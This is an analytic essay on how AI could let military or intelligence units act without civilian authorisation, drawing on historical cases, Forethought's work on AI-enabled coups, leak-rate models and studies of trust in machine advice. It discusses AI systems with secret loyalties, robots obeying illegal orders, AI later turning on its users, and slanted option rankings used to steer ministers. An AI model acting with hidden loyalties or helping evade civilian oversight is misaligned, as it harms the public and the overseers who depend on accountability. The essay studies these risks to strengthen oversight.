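Other evidence suggests that the CIA did sometimes act on its own. Helms and his colleagues did not tell John McCone, who became director in 1961, that the agency had recruited gangsters to kill Castro. In a smaller but much clearer case, CIA scientists kept about eleven grams of shellfish poison after Nixon had ordered such stocks destroyed, and nobody has suggested that he secretly wanted them to keep it.

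A single operation can have both "rogue" and "deniable" elements, so it is often a mistake to choose between the two labels. Reagan approved the sale of arms to Iran, but his staff decided on the diversion without him. Nixon wanted missile sites bombed, but he also wanted a pause, which Lavelle's command did not observe. A leader who wants a result has not thereby given the approval that the law requires or specified which means are acceptable. At Mukden, the cabinet opposed the conquest itself and accepted it only when reversing it would have meant confronting the army.

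How a leader reacts when a subordinate's unauthorized action is discovered is some evidence of what the leader wanted beforehand. De Gaulle ordered the army to resist the generals within two days. Nixon disowned Lavelle in public but privately regretted doing so, and Reagan dismissed North and called him a national hero on the same day. This evidence is imperfect because a weak government may tolerate actions it never wanted, as Tokyo did. Hints from a leader also make punishment less likely, because the leader has a reason to avoid a trial where the subordinate might repeat them.

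### What stopped each operation

| Case | Refusal | Leaks | Records | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukden, 1931 | Troops obeyed, and Tokyo's envoy sided with the plotters | A consul warned Tokyo, which failed to act | Little effect at the time | The cabinet could have withheld funds but paid |
| Algiers, 1961 | Conscripts and some commanders refused, and the revolt collapsed | Not needed, since the revolt was public | Little effect | Little effect in five days |
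| COINTELPRO, 1956–71 | Almost none | Burglars sent files to the press, and Hoover closed the programme | The FBI's own files proved the case | The FBI's regular budget covered it |
| Lavelle, 1971–72 | One sergeant objected, and his superiors overruled him | His letter to a senator ended the strikes | False forms gave the sergeant his evidence | The regular military budget covered it |
| Iran-Contra, 1984–86 | Two cabinet members opposed the arms sales but did not stop them | A magazine exposed the arms sales after a crash had exposed the supply flights | A memo and backup tapes survived the shredding | Private and foreign money bypassed Congress |
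| CIA search, 2014 | None known | The director told senators, and the press followed | The inspector general reconstructed the access | No effect |

Refusal to obey orders stopped only the revolt at Algiers, where the president had told everyone that the orders were unlawful. Leaks and accidents stopped most of the others, and records mattered mainly because they made leaks believable. Control over funding stopped none of them, because in three of the American cases the agency paid from its ordinary budget, and in Iran-Contra the organisers found money that Congress did not control.

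These cases are a biased sample, because operations that nobody exposed are missing. That makes leaks look more reliable than they are. If leaks exposed one unauthorised operation in ten and nothing else exposed any, every case historians could study would contain a leak, even though nine operations in ten stayed secret. Refusal may look less effective than it is, since an officer who quietly declines to take part can end a plan before it leaves any trace. The table therefore can't show how often any of these checks works. The four American cases also come from a country that holds public inquiries and releases its files, and services elsewhere may have done as much or more without leaving historians any records.

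## How could AI replace the people an unauthorised operation needs?

All six operations depended on people who could have refused to help or told someone outside. AI that did those people's jobs would weaken both checks. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of how this might happen. They write mainly about presidents and the heads of AI companies, but also count military officials among the people most likely to attempt a coup with AI. Much of their argument applies equally to a general, or to an intelligence office that wants to do something its minister would forbid.

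In their account, AI systems could replace human staff and obey one person, and a few people could have exclusive access to very strong capabilities. AI systems could also have secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to serve someone other than their apparent user or owner, although an AI developer is better placed to plant these than a military unit is.

### Staff that obey one person

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can stop cooperating. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where soldiers who had seized power handed it back because so much of society was unhappy with how they governed. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI might let such a regime replace the people who would not work with it.

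Forethought expects pressure to make AI systems follow the law, especially in armed forces, where scrutiny would be heavy, and does not expect them to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. But leaders have the authority to demand obedient systems, and they have everyday reasons to want them long before they think of seizing power. It is also hard to specify in advance what a system should do when two authorities disagree about what is legal, and a government at war may not wait for an answer. In one of the paper's scenarios, officials facing a rival power buy robots to replace soldiers and train them to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody decides which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

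A colonel can't command a whole army, but an unauthorised operation may need only one command's staff. According to Forethought, today's military AI systems follow instructions and rely on human operators to make sure those instructions are lawful. Suppose a headquarters replaces a section of thirty people with one officer and a set of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools and little supervision. The officer's instructions then no longer go through anyone who might ask which minister approved them. The AI only has to accept its user's claim to authority; it doesn't have to be disloyal to the government. A sergeant usually accepts a colonel's authority too, but can become suspicious and write to a senator.

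Whom military AI obeys also affects who could misuse it. Robots that took orders only from the president would be useless to a rebellious general but ideal for a president attempting a self-coup. If they obeyed the nearest commander instead, a president would find it harder to misuse them, but each commander would have a force without soldiers who could refuse orders.

AI staff are easier to oversee than people in one respect. A human aide can act on an unwritten hint, but an AI agent needs instructions, and the software that runs it can record those instructions and every step that follows. The Iran-Contra investigators had to rely on one surviving memo and some forgotten backup tapes. With a full log, they could have seen who asked for what, and when. Logs help only if the unit cannot switch them off or withhold them, and the FBI's "do not file" procedure shows how carefully an agency can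 plan to keep records from outsiders. Fifty agents working day and night would also produce more text than an inspector could read, so the inspector would need AI to review it.

### Strong capabilities in few hands

Obedient AI staff would give plotters less of an advantage if everyone else had AI that was just as good. Forethought therefore also considers the case where only a few people have access to systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy or breaking into computers. It expects fewer companies to stay at the frontier as costs rise and AI speeds up the leaders' research. Governments may also merge projects for security reasons.

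Access could also narrow inside each company. Many employees now use the strongest models because they need them to build the next ones, but they will no longer need them for that once AI does the research. Managers will probably restrict access to dangerous capabilities, and may exempt themselves. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and warn that a company could accumulate power this way without anyone outside detecting it.

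Secrecy rules could have the same effect inside a government. Agencies give their most sensitive tools to as few people as possible, usually for good reasons. In one of Forethought's scenarios, only a handful of officers have clearance to use the strongest cyber capabilities. Ministers, legislators and inspectors general would be supervising a unit whose tools they had never used. In Feaver's terms, the agent already knows more than the principal, and exclusive access would widen that gap. An inspector might be unable to judge whether a project that once took a hundred people now takes three.

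AI companies already restrict access to some models. In 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release publicly because it could find and exploit software flaws on its own. The company gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their defences. This kept the model away from criminals, but it also let one company decide who could use it to protect themselves. Forethought proposes that several bodies share such capabilities and monitor one another's use of them.

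However, a military unit can rarely get a system like this by itself. Agencies generally buy the strongest AI from companies, whose engineers know what they delivered and may run it on computers the company controls. An agency can avoid these witnesses by running a downloadable model on its own machines, though that model is usually somewhat worse.

Computing power costs money, too. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. A unit that spent $23,000 every day would spend more than $8 million a year. Somebody would have to enter that in a budget, but a large command could absorb it. In three of the American cases, the agency paid for the operation from its ordinary budget and nobody noticed. The need for computing power is a much better safeguard against a secret programme to design new weapons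 with millions of AI workers. Such a programme would need data centres, which are hard to hide from the people who build them and supply their electricity.

### What the argument assumes

Forethought's April 2025 paper assumes AI far more capable than any that existed at the time. These systems would surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, for the same amount of computation, and could do physical as well as mental work. Forethought notes that experts disagree widely about when this will happen, but that many researchers and industry leaders consider it plausible within five or ten years. It estimates that companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030 if such systems used computing power as efficiently as the human brain.

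It also assumes wide deployment. Obedient AI staff are a danger only in institutions that have adopted them, and most of the paper's routes to a military coup require fully autonomous weapons and robots to be in service already. The exception is the route in which someone secretly builds new forces. Today, building an army takes many people a long time and is almost impossible to hide, but AI that could both design and manufacture weapons might do it quickly and with few witnesses. The paper suggests that a senior officer could abuse procurement procedures to raise a personal guard in this way.

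The argument does not depend on one company dominating AI, on a particular political system, or on developers managing to give AI the goals they intend. If developers fail at this without noticing, plotters might still succeed for a time, using AI systems that later turned against them.

The plotters would not need to control all of a country's forces either. In the AXRP interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains coups by what soldiers expect of one another. Few want to fight their own side, so most join whoever seems to be winning. Davidson concludes that controlling 10 per cent of an automated force might be enough if the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Programming robots to stand still when in doubt, as a precaution, could therefore leave a determined minority unopposed. In Algiers, inaction worked against the generals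 because they needed other units to move.

An unauthorised operation short of a coup could succeed with much weaker AI than a coup would need. AI as good as a competent clerk might be enough to keep false accounts, translate messages and book cargo flights. If so, the government would have less warning than if only superhuman systems were dangerous. People or machines would still have to load the aircraft, so the paper's assumption about physical work can't be relaxed in the same way.

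### Why headcount matters for secrecy

Suppose each participant has a 2 per cent chance of exposing an operation each year, instead of the flat 1 per cent used earlier. With fifty participants, the chance that it stays secret for a year is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. With five, it is 0.98^5, or about 90 per cent. Given the gain and penalties in the first row of the earlier example, the unit would obey if it needed fifty people but would act if it needed 26 or fewer.

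The 2 per cent is invented. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate a real rate. He wanted to show that a faked moon landing, for example, would require an impossible number of people to keep quiet. If p is the chance that one person exposes a secret in a year, and N people know it, the chance that at least one of them does so in a year is

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

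Treating φ as a steady yearly rate, the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

Grimes used this to estimate p from three secrets that had come out, assuming that each had by then reached at least an even chance of exposure. For the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, he used 30,000 people and six years, and got about 4 in a million per person per year. He got almost the same rate for the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, using 6,700 people and 25 years. For a scandal over unreliable forensic tests at the FBI's laboratory, he used 500 people and six years, and got about 2.5 in 10,000.

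Even the highest of these rates is about eighty times lower than 2 per cent. If it were right for a small military operation, fifty people could keep a secret for a year almost as easily as five, and replacing 45 of them with AI would hardly reduce the risk of a leak. But Grimes deliberately chose low estimates. He counted whole workforces, although most employees of the National Security Agency probably knew nothing about PRISM. The same method gives 0.44 per cent if it counts only the 28 analysts who compared hairs at the FBI laboratory. That figure is also rough, because Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the scandal, was an explosives chemist and not one of the 28.

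The table multiplies out the chance that a secret survives at each rate, with a constant number of people.

| Yearly leak rate per person | 50 people, one year | 5 people, one year | 50 people, five years | 5 people, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (invented) | 36% | 90% | 0.6% | 60% |
| 0.44% (28 FBI hair analysts) | 80% | 98% | 33% | 90% |
| 0.0245% (500 FBI laboratory staff) | 98.8% | 99.9% | 94% | 99.4% |
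| 0.0004% (30,000 NSA staff) | 99.98% | Over 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

At the two higher rates, cutting the number of people makes a large difference over five years. At the lower ones it makes little.

Readers soon found a mistake in Grimes's paper. One, nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that Grimes had used an equation for a fixed rate of exposure even where the number of conspirators changed. As a result, some of his graphs showed the chance that a secret had already come out falling over time, which is impossible. Grimes fixed the equations that March and explained in *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) that the results for groups of constant size still stood, as did his conclusions.

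Another commenter in the same thread objected that three cases, one with a leak rate more than fifty times that of the other two, cannot support a general value for p. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest. That is a fair defence of his conclusion about vast hoaxes, which even a tiny leak rate would expose, but it doesn't help much with a group of fifty. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used the corrected equation but took the leak rate from the earlier paper.

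The three cases also differ from an unauthorised military operation. PRISM had the approval of the executive and a secret court, and doctors published articles about the Tuskegee study in medical journals during the study. People who think their work is lawful have less reason to expose it. But all three secrets came out, so the sample has the same bias as the six past cases. Nobody has good data on how often participants in unauthorised operations talk.

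A single rate also hides differences between people. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" if its members risk little and gain a lot by defecting. Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed PRISM, had a lot to lose and went ahead anyway. A commander with AI staff could choose whom to do without, and would presumably start with the people most likely to object. In Lavelle's command, removing one sergeant would have protected secrecy more than removing twenty loyal officers.

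AI also creates new witnesses. Somebody has to install the system, keep it running and fix it when it fails, and the supplier's staff may see how the unit uses it. If AI replaced 45 of the 50 participants but required 10 technicians, the chance of keeping the operation secret for a year would be about 74 per cent at the 2 per cent rate. If each technician were an outsider with a 5 per cent chance of reporting the operation, the chance of secrecy would fall to about 54 per cent. Technicians may not understand what they see, though, especially if the unit can describe its work as an ordinary classified project.

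### Which staff AI can stand in for

The best-known measurements of what AI agents can do come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI agent fails half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts this length at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

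The trend is more certain than the 27-hour figure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tested. However, a plausible systematic error in the human timings could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true figure could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

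These results are for civilian computer work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes its tasks as a test of the skills needed for research or software engineering, and the people METR timed were professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The measurements do not show that AI can replace a soldier, a quartermaster or a spy.

Work inside companies is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares test-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete with the figures OpenAI and Google report from their own research. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of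 tasks that involved checking on the training of new models, but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models.

Reliability matters more in a secret operation than in an office. If an operation has twenty steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is only about 1 per cent. A software company can check each step and try again, and so can plotters if the mistake stays on the unit's own computers. But a mistake that outsiders can see may end the operation, as the loss of one supply aircraft did in Nicaragua. Plotters would probably keep people to check the AI's work, which limits how many AI could replace.

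AI could already take over much of the analysis in an unauthorised operation. It can translate, summarise and search files, work that used to occupy large numbers of intelligence staff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. An intelligence office that used AI in the same way would need fewer junior analysts, who are often the ones who see raw reports and can tell when a superior has misrepresented them.

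Planning is harder for AI, because nobody can check a plan automatically before it is carried out. Developers have made their largest gains with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success and so works best where success is easy to verify. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This weakness may do little to protect civilian control. The planners of an unauthorised operation are usually its leaders, as Itagaki and Ishiwara were at Mukden, so replacing them would remove few witnesses.

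AI is closest to replacing specialists in cyber operations. The work happens on computers, an agent can often tell at once whether it has succeeded, and Claude Mythos showed in 2026 that a model could find and exploit security flaws without expert help. Even without AI, a cyber unit may be small, as only five CIA employees took part in improperly accessing the Senate's files in 2014. AI would let a similar group do much more, but the group would still leave traces with the target, which has its own records and security staff who don't answer to the unit's commander.

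In logistics, AI can do paperwork such as scheduling deliveries, filling in orders and reconciling accounts, but not most of the lifting and driving. If it also approved payments, it could replace the clerks who might have questioned an unusual one. Other people would still handle the goods at warehouses and ports, and bank staff would see the payments. Iran-Contra's organisers, for example, needed pilots as well as bookkeepers.

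### Armed force

Evidence that AI can replace people is weakest for jobs that involve using armed force. A Forethought paper cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 with mass production. The estimate doesn't cover what robots can do, and the paper acknowledges that they need significant technical progress before they can match people at all tasks.

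An aircraft with no pilot on board still needs many people to operate it. In 2011 the US Air Force estimated that keeping one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took about 168 people, including crews who flew it from the ground, mechanics, and analysts who watched its video. AI could take over much of the analysis and some of the flying. But the drone would still need a base, fuel, spare parts and weapons, and the people who supplied them could refuse to cooperate, as many French conscripts refused to move at Algiers.

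This objection would no longer apply if robots also refuelled, repaired and guarded the machines, as in the scenario Forethought describes. Until then, the number of people AI could replace depends mostly on how much of the work is physical. Suppose that thirty of fifty participants handle aircraft, cargo and security, and the other twenty work at desks. If AI replaced eighteen of the desk workers but required four technicians, 36 people would remain, and at the 2 per cent leak rate the chance of keeping the operation secret for a year would rise from 36 per cent to only 48 per cent. If all fifty worked at desks and AI replaced all but five, nine people would remain, including the four technicians, and the chance would rise to 83 per cent. Intelligence and cyber offices could therefore replace most of the people who might expose an operation well before an infantry brigade could.

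## How could AI let an agency shape what civilian leaders know and decide?

An agency doesn't need to act without its minister's approval if it can influence what the minister approves. Officers have long used misleading reports to get the orders they wanted. Many armed forces now also use decision-support systems, software that sorts information and suggests targets, assessments or options to a human who decides. Whoever configures such a system influences every decision that relies on it. The officers who brief the minister may believe the system's output themselves, so the minister may have no reason to be suspicious.

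If a minister approves an operation because she was deceived, the operation is still unauthorised. The case is harder to classify if the agency gives her accurate information but ranks it in a way that favours one option. She knows what she is approving and could have asked for more information, so her approval is probably legally valid, even though the agency has made much of the choice for her.

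### The unequal dialogue

The political scientist Eliot Cohen described the proper relationship between civilian leaders and generals as an "unequal dialogue". Both sides speak frankly, but civilians can question military advice as hard as they like and have the last word. In *The New Unequal Dialogue*, Echevarria (2020) argues that AI could make the dialogue more equal, or even tilt it towards the military. He writes that military advice has until now been a matter of opinion, which civilians can overrule.

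Echevarria's main example is from 2003, when General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told senators that stabilising Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Donald Rumsfeld and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, dismissed the estimate as "wildly off the mark". They could do so easily because it rested on Shinseki's own experience. Echevarria, who calls his article speculative, thinks such advice would be much harder to dismiss if AI had tested it against historical cases, war games and simulations. Civilians would keep the legal right to decide, but they would have little to gain from contradicting a system with a good record, especially as the American public respects officers more than politicians.

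Echevarria also raises the possibility that a more equal dialogue would lead to better decisions. The Iraq example gives this some support, since Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz were badly wrong. Anyone who accepts Feaver and Kohn's view that civilians have a right to be wrong will still object, because making an accurate forecast does not give someone the authority to decide.

Civilian leaders still have to decide how to act on a forecast. *Prediction and Judgment*, an article by Goldfarb and Lindsay, argues that AI makes prediction easier and so makes good data and clear judgment more valuable. Software might estimate that a strike has an 80 per cent chance of destroying a missile base. Civilians should judge whether that chance is worth the risk of a wider war. Better forecasts need not take that judgment away from them, but an agency's software can if it combines the forecast and the judgment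 in a single score.

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) gives civilians another reason to ask questions. Commercial AI does well where data is plentiful, systems have many chances to train, and institutions keep conditions fairly stable. But war is rare and chaotic, and enemies deliberately change their behaviour. Lindsay recalls the computer scientist David Parnas, who resigned from an advisory panel on Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme and objected that nobody could test the programme's software under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for.

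Lindsay's joke that war at machine speed is always ten years away is out of date for targeting, but his argument holds up better for forecasts of how a war will go. Software can learn to recognise missile launchers from a great many images, but there have been few wars from which it could learn how a particular government will react to losing them. A minister therefore has much better grounds for doubting an estimate of the enemy's reaction than an estimate of what is in a photograph. Lindsay also expects armed forces that adopt AI to become more complicated, with more people needed to build, supply and repair their systems, so she may have trouble finding out who produced either estimate.

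### Choosing what the minister sees

No minister can read everything an intelligence service collects, so somebody has to choose what ministers see. When analysts choose by hand, many of them would have to leave things out to slant the selection, and any of them may object. With a software filter, one office can set the rule that applies to every report. The selection can also be slanted without anyone intending it, because a system that learns from the reports commanders opened in the past will tend to show ministers what commanders found important. The standard form in General Lavelle's command had a similar effect without AI, because it had no entry for hostile radar.

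In May 2026 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told a House subcommittee that the Maven Smart System gives a single view to everyone from front-line operators to the president (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The system has more than 50,000 users. A shared view makes it harder for a command to tell the president one thing while its own staff see another. But if the system wrongly filters something out, everyone may miss it.

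An agency can select which options leaders see, as well as which reports. Suppose a hostile state has moved missiles within range of a city, and a defence minister asks the responsible command what she can do. The command's AI system scores each option out of ten on four criteria and sends her the top three in order. The command chose the criteria, giving military effect half the weight, speed 30 per cent, and civilian safety and low risk of escalation 10 per cent each. It also told the system to discard any option that scored below five for military effect.

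| Option | Military effect | Speed | Civilian safety | Low escalation risk | Command's weighting | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Bomb the missile base and a headquarters | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 | 7.4 | 5.5 |
| B. Bomb the missile base only | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| C. Hit launchers after they leave the base | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 5.5 | 6.25 |
| D. Move air defences to the city | 3 | 5 | 10 | 9 | Discarded | 6.75 |

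The minister sees A, B and C, in that order. With equal weights, D, which she never sees, would come first and A would come last. Every score in the table could be accurate, so it wouldn't help her to ask whether the system is reliable or whether a human checked its work.

She would learn more by asking which options the system discarded, and under what rule, because the answer would bring D back to her attention. She should also ask who set the weights and how much they would have to change to alter the ranking. The command gave civilian safety and escalation a combined weight of 20 per cent. If that rose above 36 per cent, with the other two criteria shrinking in proportion, B would overtake A. She might still prefer A, but she would know that it ranked first because of the command's priorities.

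A staff officer with a spreadsheet could produce the same ranking. But if an AI system learned to rank options from past decisions, its ranking is harder to question, because the system may have no explicit weights to inspect. The minister's staff could still change the instructions and run the system again, if the command let them use it.

### Do people defer to machines?

Brooks, whose work on professionalism came up earlier, expects AI to widen the gap between what officers and civilians know. In *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, published by War on the Rocks, she writes that civilians may come to suspect officers of hiding behind the technology. She compares baffling machine advice to a move that Google's AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which puzzled him so much that he left the room. Brooks thinks civilians may discount advice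 they can't understand, whereas Echevarria expects them to defer.

Psychologists call over-trust in machine advice "automation bias", and the tendency to reject it in favour of one's own judgment, even when the machine is more reliable, "algorithm aversion". Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for both in a 2022 study, published in 2024, of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, China and Russia. Over-trust was most common among people who knew a little about AI, and it levelled off among those who knew a lot. If the pattern holds for politicians, a minister who has had one briefing on AI may be more likely to over-trust it than one who has had none.

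In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

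In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the public. Those rates include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets also knew more about AI, and they took part three years after the public, when AI tools had become far more common.

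Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which they treat as a sign of algorithm aversion. That figure is probably much too high, because it seems to include every round in which the AI agreed with the cadet and there was nothing to change. With five easy rounds per cadet and AI advice in four-ninths of them, there should have been about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, close to the 516 reported in the paper.

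Cadets in the experiment changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when they read that testing was still under way. These descriptions had no connection with whether the advice was right, though Kahn and colleagues see the difference as well-calibrated trust. An agency could gain the same influence over civilian leaders by writing its own description of how well it has tested a system.

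Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross ran two larger experiments with a more realistic task, published as *Black Box Warfare* (2026), using a replica they had built of an AI targeting system and 2,015 serving members of the Israeli military. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but warns against relying too much on one study.

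These results suggest that showing a minister more information may not always protect her. If she reacted as the soldiers did, a command could win her approval by adding supporting detail of its own choosing, or by having an officer present the machine's recommendation as a human analyst's. The experiment compared trust in machines with trust in people, but a decision-maker can trust both too much.

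A commenter on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) wondered whether the soldiers were more careful because researchers were watching. Press reports had described Israeli operators in Gaza approving suggestions from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those early reports were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the most important human decision was made when commanders set that threshold, well before any operator looked at a name.

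At least one study of trust in AI has surveyed senior officers. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, some of whom will become generals and admirals. Each rated their trust in AI in nine imaginary wartime situations. They trusted it more when it was very precise, did not kill, left humans some control and was subject to international rules. The scenarios described a new military technology used by the Army in a large war, so the results give little evidence of how an officer would treat a machine's advice on whether to start one, although Lushenko presents them as evidence about strategic decisions.

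None of these studies tested ministers. A minister could do better than the people studied because she has advisers, usually has more than ten seconds to decide, and can ask a rival agency. She could also do worse, because there is often no correct answer to check against and she depends on others for nearly all the facts. The West Point experiment could measure only whether people followed bad advice, not what Kahn and colleagues call errors of omission, where people fail to act because the system never alerted them. A minister who never sees option D makes this second kind of error.

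### Decisions that move too fast to review

Stanley told Congress on 14 May that Maven and a related data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. That is more than 170 targets a day, even if the strikes are spread over the whole period up to his testimony. One civilian official could not review them all at that rate, because spending ten minutes on each would take about 29 hours a day.

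Stanley, who runs the programme and was asking Congress to support it, gives two different measures in his statement of how much time it saves. He says that the systems cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", and later that they cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the region from weeks to hours. These may refer to different stages of the work, but he does not explain. On staffing, Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that, before 2026, an Army corps using Maven needed only twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

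The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House of Representatives body that does not write legislation, held a hearing on military AI in Washington on 16 September 2026. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026) lists five witnesses, from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported their view that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under control. They were warning that speed could weaken human checks, not presenting evidence that a particular commander had escaped them.

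Human review of AI-generated targets doesn't settle whether civilians are in control, because the commander who makes the final decision is a soldier. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* defends the current system by pointing out that analysts verify intelligence, lawyers review strikes, and Army doctrine makes the commander the final authority on targets. That is a reasonable answer to the fear of machines choosing whom to kill, but a general could personally study and approve every strike without the minister knowing about any of them. A House bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) has the same gap, since it would require commanders to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, which keeps the check within the command.

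Civilians have rarely approved every target in a large war, and in the Iran war their own leaders wanted speed. Lee (2026), in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators AI gave the military an advantage in "targeting cycles". Civilians normally set rules beforehand and review results afterwards. Faster targeting makes both jobs more important, and Congress has had difficulty with the review. *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Presses on AI-Enabled Drone Strikes and Human Oversight*, from Sen. Mark Kelly's office, describes Kelly, a member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, asking officials whether they were using AI to choose targets in Iran at all. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still setting out what members should ask about this use of AI.

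Speed can also expand what an existing civilian order allows in practice. Shereshevsky imagines a human process that finds a hundred lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds fifty in a day, or more than 18,000 in a year. His concern, which he says is theoretical, is that armed forces used to hold back partly because they could not attack everything the law allowed. If a minister authorised strikes on enemy depots, the human process would lead to a small campaign, but the AI system could allow a very large one without anyone disobeying her. She could prevent this by setting a maximum number of strikes or an end date as well as specifying the type of target.

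In a crisis, a minister's deadline for a decision may come from the command's software. If an officer tells the minister that a launcher will move in ten minutes, the minister has no time to find out how the software produced that estimate. She can decide in advance what should happen if time runs out before she has an answer, and have someone check later how often such deadlines were real.

### AI in the hands of civilian overseers

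AI could also make civilians less dependent on military briefers. Joseph Votel, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that he supports AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people. A minister's office or a legislative committee has even more material to review and far fewer staff. AI could let them search original reports instead of relying on summaries, run the same query on several agencies' files, and look for discrepancies in the results.

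In Lavelle's case, software that compared his command's false forms with the wing's truthful summaries could have found the contradiction within days. The sergeant's letter reached a senator's office more than six weeks after the first false report. Such a comparison requires no difficult forecasting, and anyone can check the result by reading the two documents side by side.

Civilians could also commission their own analysis. Brooks and Echevarria both expect them to try, and Echevarria foresees an arms race in which each side pays for better predictions. He worries that the company supplying the predictions would become a third party in the dialogue and might further weaken the civilians' position. This is a real risk for strategic forecasts, because a minister would be replacing one estimate she can't check with another. The risk is smaller for searching and comparing records.

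Overseers who use AI are limited more by their access to data than by the quality of the software. When Senate staff worked on the CIA's network, some documents disappeared, and an AI assistant could not have searched those. To detect such losses reliably, overseers need their own copy of the files, or a list of them that the agency cannot alter. Search tools also cannot recover information that an agency never collected, such as assessments of Taliban control in Afghanistan after the American command stopped making them.

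## Would an AI system refuse an unauthorised or unlawful order?

American service members must obey lawful orders and disobey unlawful ones. If an order is clearly illegal, a soldier who carries it out cannot use a superior's command as a defence. In less obvious cases, the Manual for Courts-Martial lets a court infer that a military order was lawful, so a soldier who refuses risks being wrong.

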